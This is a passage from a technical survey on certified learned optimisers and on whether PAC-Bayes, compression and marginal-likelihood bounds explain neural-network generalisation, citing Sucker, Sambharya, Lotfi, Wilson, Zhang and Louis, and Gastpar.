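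Sucker and Ochs replace this criterion with the average loss over a distribution of problems, so rare problems count for little. Learned values can also be larger because a step that does harm alone can help as part of a sequence. Suppose every problem has one direction with curvature 100 and one with curvature 1, so the limit $2/L$ is 0.02. With a constant step size of 0.01, the error in the flat direction shrinks by 1% per step and takes about 458 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting value. But a step of 0.01 followed by a step of 1 solves the problem exactly. The first removes all the error in the steep direction, and the second, at fifty times the limit, removes the error in the flat direction.

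Learning methods find such sequences from data. *Learning Acceleration Algorithms for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization with Certified Robustness* (Sambharya, Bok and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that learns a separate step size and momentum value for each iteration from only ten training problems. Momentum adds a share of the previous move to the next one. On sparse coding, which reconstructs a signal from a few components, the method took 22 iterations on average to reach an error of 0.0001, compared with 60 for Nesterov's accelerated method, the standard choice. An earlier method that learned only step sizes set nearly all of them above $2/L$.

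Theory has begun to support these findings. Sambharya and colleagues cite recent proofs that occasional very long steps speed up gradient descent even in the worst case. The older limit came partly from requiring progress at every step.

### What the certificates for learned optimisers promise

Sucker, Fadili and Ochs (2024), in *Learning-to-Optimize with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees*, go further and replace the update rule with a small neural network that chooses the direction and length of each step. They certify the learned algorithm with a PAC-Bayes bound in which each example is a whole optimisation problem. With 95% confidence, the bound gives an upper limit on the average loss after a fixed number of iterations on new problems from the same distribution.

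An algorithm that is fast on most problems and diverges on the rest would make this average meaningless. Sucker and colleagues therefore count only the runs that reach a target level of loss, and restrict the prior to settings that do so on at least 95% of problems. The posterior cannot put weight where the prior has none, so it is limited to the same settings. They have to estimate each setting's success rate by running it on validation problems, so a bad setting occasionally gets through.

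They ran four experiments:

- On quadratic functions, the learned algorithm beat the heavy-ball method, a classical form of momentum, by orders of magnitude.
- On blurred and noisy images, it came close to the best attainable loss after five iterations.
- On the lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero, it needed about 100 iterations to match what a standard accelerated method achieved in 5,000.
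- When training a small neural network, it reached in about 25 iterations a loss that the popular optimiser Adam did not reach in 200, even after a search over 100 step sizes for Adam.

Sucker and colleagues say the bounds are not tight. In the first three experiments, the bounds were still low enough to guarantee that the learned algorithm beats the standard one. For the neural network, the bound guarantees only that the learned algorithm is roughly as good as Adam on average.

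A rough calculation shows why the bounds are loose. A loss with no maximum needs a different penalty from the basic bound's, and for a loss that is never negative one can use

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,\big(\mathrm{KL} + \ln(1/\delta)\big)}{n}}$$

times the root mean square of the loss. Sucker and colleagues used 250 problems for the bound and a prior on 100 sampled settings. Singling out one of 100 equally weighted settings costs 4.6 nats, so the penalty is about a quarter of the root mean square. But a few bad problems can dominate that number. If one problem in a hundred ends with a loss 1,000 times the typical one, the root mean square is about 100 times the typical loss and the penalty is about 25 times it. In the quadratic experiment, instabilities on a few problems did pull the mean loss far above the median.

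The certificate also does not guarantee that the algorithm converges if the user runs it for more than the chosen number of iterations. It covers the average over the posterior, while the curves in the experiments show only the setting with the most posterior weight.

### Problems from a different source

All these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the sample. If they don't, the two-step sequence above can diverge. For example, if a new problem has a direction with curvature 50, the short step halves the error in that direction and the long step multiplies it by $-49$, so each repeat of the sequence makes the error 24.5 times larger. Yet the problem is well within the class that $L = 100$ describes, and a constant step of 0.01 would solve it.

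Sambharya and colleagues produced such a failure with a mild change, tripling the variance of the signals in the sparse coding task and changing nothing else. With or without momentum, the learned step sizes gave a final error at least eight orders of magnitude larger than the initial error. They also object that a probabilistic guarantee allows arbitrarily poor performance on a particular problem, and that the assumption of independent examples is often unrealistic. A controller that steers a drone, for example, solves its problems in sequence, and each depends on the last.

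Sambharya and colleagues therefore also certify the worst case. For a given sequence of step sizes and momentum values, performance estimation finds the smallest number $\gamma$ such that, on every problem in the class, the final error is at most $\gamma$ times the squared distance from the starting point to the solution. The calculation is a convex optimisation problem whose size does not depend on the number of variables. During training, they add a penalty whenever $\gamma$ exceeds a target.

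| Method, on sparse coding | Worst-case $\gamma$ | Iterations to reach an error of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Nesterov's method | 0.010 | 60 |
| Learned, no worst-case penalty | infinite | 22 |
| Learned, with worst-case penalty | 0.100 | 29 |

The penalty brought every step size back below $2/L$, but the method needed seven more iterations. On the signals with tripled variance, the certified method did not diverge, and after 30 iterations its error was one sixth of that of Nesterov's method. Learning therefore kept most of its gain with the smaller step sizes, probably because the momentum values could still adapt to the task.

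The worst-case certificate has limits too. Its calculation grows with the number of iterations, and the longest sequence that Sambharya and colleagues trained had 40 iterations. It also covers only problems in the assumed class. In their logistic regression experiment, they set $L$ to the largest curvature among the training problems, so the certificate would not cover a new dataset with more curvature.

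No single number like $L$ describes every input that a prompt or judge might receive, so this kind of worst-case certificate is not available for them. Lamb and colleagues' guarantee for a judge applies only while the monitored model, its system prompt and sampling settings, and the mix of user requests stay the same. If any of these changes, the user needs a fresh labelled sample and a new certificate.

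## Whether a numerically tight bound explains generalisation

On the two larger datasets, the bounds for language-model judges came within three points of the test error, but they do not explain why so few bits were enough to teach a judge its task. As defenders of data-dependent priors pointed out, a held-out test can also give a tight guarantee without explaining why the predictor works. A bound explains generalisation only if the quantity that makes it small is also the reason the predictor does well on new data. Researchers disagree about whether any current bound meets that condition.

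### Compression bounds

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) make the strongest claim that tight bounds explain generalisation, in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*. Their argument is a form of Occam's razor. A network with a short description can memorise few accidental features of the sample, so if it also fits the sample, it should generalise.

Ordinary network files are far too long for this, since even a million weights of one bit each gave a vacuous bound in the earlier example. Lotfi and colleagues therefore train a network that is short from the start:

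1. Draw random starting weights $\theta_0$, and a random matrix $P$ that maps $d$ numbers to a change in all the weights, with $d$ far smaller than the number of weights. Train only the $d$ numbers $w$ in $\theta = \theta_0 + Pw$. The random draws do not depend on the data, so they add nothing to the description.
2. Round each of the $d$ numbers to one of $L$ values, and learn those values too.
3. Encode the rounded numbers so that common values get shorter codes. If $H$ is the entropy of the values in bits, the file needs at most $\lceil dH \rceil + L(16 + \lceil \log_2 d \rceil) + 2$ bits. The middle term records the $L$ values and how often each occurs.
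4. Add a few bits for the settings tried along the way, convert the total to nats, and use it as the KL divergence in Catoni's bound.

For CIFAR-10, the best choice was $d = 3{,}500$ and $L = 7$. The file took about 1.2 KB, or 0.14 nats for each of the 50,000 training images. The table gives the 95% bounds on the error rate.

| Data | Compressed size | Bound | Best earlier method | Bound after pre-training on other images | Bound with part of the data in the prior |
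|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.4 KB | 11.6% | 21.7% | 9.0% | 1.4% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.8 KB | 32.8% | 46.5% | 28.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.2 KB | 58.2% | 89.9% | 35.1% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.1 KB | 94.6% | 100% | 81.3% | 44.4% |

The last column has the tightest bounds, but Lotfi and colleagues argue that these explain the least. The best results there came from $d = 0$, where the network learned from 50% or 80% of the images and then did not change. The bound then amounts to a held-out test, as critics of data-dependent priors had suspected. Any claim to explain learning from scratch has to rest on the third column, where the bound for CIFAR-10 is 58.2%.

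Experiments that change the structure of the data give better evidence for an explanation. On CIFAR-10, Lotfi and colleagues compared a convolutional network, which looks for local patterns in an image, with a fully connected network. Both had 500,000 weights, and the bound for the convolutional network was lower. When the pixels were shuffled, the convolutional network became much less compressible and its bound became the worse of the two. On rotated digits, a network designed to handle rotation compressed better than an ordinary one of the same size, but this advantage disappeared on upright digits. One would expect these changes if compressibility were connected to why networks generalise well.

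With shuffled labels, the bound was 100% at every $d$. As with Gibbs posteriors and coin-flip labels, no method could do much better, because storing a network that fits random labels almost always takes a file about as long as the list of labels. For ten classes, a file of that length gives a bound of about 90%, the error rate of guessing.

The bound does not explain the effect of width. It was lowest for a network with slightly more weights than training images and rose for larger ones, although larger networks tend to generalise better. The guarantee also covers only the compressed network. The 58.2% and the file size imply that this network misclassified nearly a third of its training images, whereas a normally trained one misclassifies almost none.

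### Wilson's defence

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) defends these bounds as part of a larger argument. Wilson, who also worked on the compression bounds, argues that a learner need not rule out complicated solutions if it prefers simple ones. One example is a 15th-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. On three regression problems, it did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial at every sample size. A 150th-order version can fit pure noise perfectly and still describe structured data reasonably well, so fitting noise is not peculiar to neural networks and does not show that a model will generalise badly.

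Wilson also applies a test that Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2021. If a measure has the same value for natural labels and random ones, it can't be a good measure of generalisation. File-size bounds pass this test, but the VC dimension fails because it depends on all the rules that a network could learn, not on the one it did learn.

Wilson then answers several common objections:

- Some people object that PAC-Bayes bounds cover only random draws from a posterior. With a discrete set of predictors, as with prompts, the posterior can put all its weight on one.
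- Others object that weights are continuous, but computers store them with finite precision.
- The length of the shortest program that produces a network is uncomputable, but any file that stores the network gives an upper limit.
- A badly chosen prior makes the bound looser, but it does not make it invalid.
- In reply to the charge that the compressed networks are unrealistic, Wilson says that networks trained in a small subspace often perform nearly as well as the originals.
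- To those who say that the bounds loosen as networks grow, Wilson replies that recent ones tighten.

The first four answers are correct, but they are about whether the bounds are valid. The last two matter more for explanation but are weaker. Wilson cites the 2022 compression bounds among those that tighten as networks grow, but they loosened in the main experiment on network size. They did tighten over part of the range in an experiment with 20% label noise, where the test error also rose and then fell as the network grew, but those bounds were between about 85% and 90%. Wilson's example of a surprisingly tight bound, 16.6% for CIFAR-10, is the one with 80% of the images in the prior.

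Later bounds for language models address some of this. The loss on text has no maximum and neighbouring tokens depend on each other, so Sanae Lotfi, Marc Finzi and others adapted the theory. According to Wilson, the newer bounds are non-vacuous for models with billions of parameters, do not require compressing the model, and are consistent with scaling laws for how loss falls as model size and data increase.

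### The fragility audit

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, separated the compression bound into its parts and computed each for growing samples of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The training error of the compressed network was large and rose with the sample size until it was close to the test error. The KL divergence stayed almost flat at both $d = 3{,}500$ and $d = 10{,}000$. They conclude that the bound is tight mainly because the training error is large, so it reflects the quality of the compression more than the reason the original network generalises.

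The formula for the file size explains why the KL term is flat. With $d = 3{,}500$ and seven values, a file cannot exceed 10,024 bits, or 1.22 KB, which is practically the size that Lotfi and colleagues reported. The file was already as long as its format allowed, so more data could not lengthen it. However, their full method chooses $d$ separately for each dataset: 1,000 for MNIST, 2,500 for FashionMNIST, 3,500 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for CIFAR-100. The complexity term therefore does increase with the difficulty of the data if $d$ can vary. The audit kept $d$ fixed in each plot, so it does not show whether the best $d$ also grows with the sample size.

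Most of the audit concerns measures that researchers compute from the trained weights, often without expecting a valid numerical bound. Zhang and Louis changed one training setting at a time and checked whether a measure moved when the test error did not. One such measure, the path norm, adds up the products of squared weights along every route through the network. For ResNet-50, a standard image network, on FashionMNIST, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the sample grew. Switching to the optimiser Adam at the same step size reduced it to about 0.1, and it no longer fell steadily. Making the step size ten times smaller brought it back above 100,000, and neither change moved the test error much.

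Their PAC-Bayes example is the measure

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{\|w\|^2}{4\sigma^2} + \ln\frac{n}{\delta} + 10\right)},$$

where $\|w\|$ is the length of the weight vector and $\sigma$ the size of the random noise that the posterior adds to the weights. It was steadier than the path norm, but its learning curves for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 were nearly identical, although the test errors were clearly different. With 10,000 images and stochastic gradient descent, it stayed between 12 and 13 however many labels Zhang and Louis corrupted.

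They also prove that, in networks whose predictions stay the same when all the weights are multiplied by a constant, two training schedules can produce the same function at every step while the weights become exponentially larger under one of them. In an MNIST experiment with such schedules, the PAC-Bayes measures and path norms rose by many orders of magnitude while the test error stayed near 10%.

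To compare measures, Zhang and Louis trained three architectures on two datasets with different optimisers, step sizes and stopping rules. They then paired runs whose test errors were within one point of each other and calculated the typical factor by which each measure differed within a pair. This factor was 1.7 for the PAC-Bayes measure above, 1.09 for a version that adjusts the noise to the size of each weight, 2.9 for the path norm, and about $10^{28}$ for the product of the layers' largest stretching factors. The number of weights was perfectly stable, but it does not predict generalisation in modern networks, and Zhang and Louis accept that stability alone does not make a measure an explanation.

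### The probability that random weights fit the data

The audit's better-behaved rival comes from Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*. Louis is an author of both papers. The bound concerns two-class problems and depends on $P(S)$, called the marginal likelihood, which is the probability that a network with random weights labels all $n$ training examples correctly. Suppose we draw a network $h$ from the prior, keeping only networks that make no training errors. Then, for all but a fraction $\delta$ of samples and a fraction $\delta'$ of draws,

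$$-\ln(1 - R(h)) < \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)} + \ln n + \ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta'}}{n-1}.$$

With 10,000 examples, $P(S) = e^{-1{,}000}$ and both failure probabilities at 0.05, the error rate is below 9.7%.

Like Maurer's bound for a Gibbs posterior at zero temperature, Valle-Pérez and Louis's bound depends on a share of the prior too small to estimate by drawing networks and counting. They approximate it using the fact that the outputs of an infinitely wide random network follow a joint normal distribution, known as a Gaussian process. They estimate its covariances from a modest number of random networks, then approximate the probability that all $n$ outputs fall on the correct side of the classification threshold. The computing time grows as $n^3$, which limits the method to roughly 100,000 examples.

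The prior here is over functions rather than weights. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, and a bound over weights penalises the differences between them. Valle-Pérez and Louis show that the KL divergence between distributions over functions is never larger than that between the corresponding distributions over weights.

The bound follows the learning curve because each new example multiplies $P(S)$ by the probability that a random network which fits the earlier examples also gets this one right. The complexity term $\ln(1/P(S))$ is therefore roughly the sum of the error rates at every smaller sample size. If the error rate falls as $b\,n^{-a}$, with $a$ between 0 and 1, the sum is about $b\,n^{1-a}/(1-a)$, which grows with the sample and grows faster on harder data. Dividing by $n$ gives a bound of about $1/(1-a)$ times the current error rate, or twice the error at $a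 = 1/2$.

Valle-Pérez and Louis tested the bound with 19 architectures on five image datasets. It rose with label corruption, usually ranked the datasets correctly and roughly matched how fast the errors fell with more data. It also correctly predicted that average pooling, a way of summarising neighbouring image features, would beat max pooling, and that both would beat no pooling.

Zhang and Louis then shuffled the pixels of MNIST images. Using the same shuffle for every image should not affect a fully connected network.

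| Network and shuffle | Test error | Marginal-likelihood bound |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, no shuffle | about 3% | 14.2% |
| Fully connected, same shuffle throughout | about 3% | 14.2% |
| Fully connected, independent shuffles | 49–50% | 53.2% |
| ResNet-50, no shuffle | 1.4–2.5% | 10.1% |
| ResNet-50, same shuffle throughout | 4.1–6.0% | 17.0% |
| ResNet-50, independent shuffles | 44–46% | 50.4% |

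The bound changed with the error, although it was up to seven times larger. The calculation does not include the optimiser, so the bound's stability under changes of optimiser is less impressive, and the bound cannot explain why one optimiser generalises better than another. The infinite-width shortcut also removes any effect of width and of the features that a network learns during training. Strictly, the theorem covers a random draw from the posterior, and Valle-Pérez and Louis rely on experiments to argue that ordinary training produces similar functions.

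### What no bound can do

A bound is uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every learning procedure and every source of data. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Michael Gastpar, Ido Nachum, Jonathan Shafer and Thomas Weinberger, 2023) proves that no bound computed only from the sample and the trained predictor can be uniformly tight for overparameterised models, which can fit almost any labels.

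Suppose there are a million equally likely inputs, each labelled by a coin flip, and the sample has 10,000 examples. One learner always happens to return the true labelling, so its error is 0. Another copies the labels in the sample and flips new coins for every other input, so its error is about 49.5%. In both cases, the predictor looks like a random labelling that agrees with the sample. A bound computed only from the sample and the predictor, and valid for the second learner on 95% of samples, is therefore about 50 points too high for the first.

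The bound may also depend on the learning procedure, but Gastpar and colleagues showed that this does not help if the procedure performs well on a rich enough set of problems. Suppose each input has 50 bits, and its label is whether a hidden subset of those bits contains an odd number of 1s. If the sample has 49 linearly independent inputs, exactly two subsets fit it, and a learner that picks one at random has zero error half the time. If the labels are coin flips instead, two subsets still fit and the samples look the same, but the learner's error is 50%. A bound that is valid for the coin flips is therefore 50 percentage points too high on nearly half of the samples from the hidden rule.

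The solution is to assume something about the source of the data. Knowing the input distribution is not enough in these examples, because the difficulty lies in the labels. Compression and marginal-likelihood bounds hold for every source, so they can be close to the true error only for some. They are small on natural images because the prior gives more probability to the kind of labels those images have.

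### Four tests

A bound that explains why a model generalises should track the error as the sample grows, as labels become noisier and as the architecture changes. It should also be large when the model does no better than chance. Any valid bound passes this last test on most samples, so the test can only rule out measures without a guarantee.

| Kind of bound | More data | Noisier labels | Different architecture | Large when the model fails |
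|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression, no data in the prior | Doubtful, since the KL term is flat at fixed $d$ | Yes for fully shuffled labels | Yes for convolution and rotation, no for width | Yes |
| Measures of the trained weights | No, the trend can depend on the optimiser | No, same problem | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Marginal likelihood | Yes | Yes | Mostly, but not for width | Yes |
| Gibbs posterior, calibrated on random labels | Not tested | Used for calibration | Yes, for six networks | Yes, by calibration |
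| Language-model prior for prompts | Not tested | Yes, because training error rises | No, it favoured prompts over a better linear classifier | Yes |

The marginal-likelihood bound has the best record, but held-out error would also pass all four tests while explaining nothing. The two are similar because $\ln(1/P(S))$ is roughly a sum of errors on successive examples, each counted before the learner has used that example. Unlike the learner evaluated on held-out data, the learner in this sum is defined only by the architecture and its random weights, without an optimiser, so a small bound shows that the architecture already favoured functions like the true one. It leaves open why random networks favour natural labels so strongly, which is the same question that Picard-Weibel and colleagues raised about every prior.
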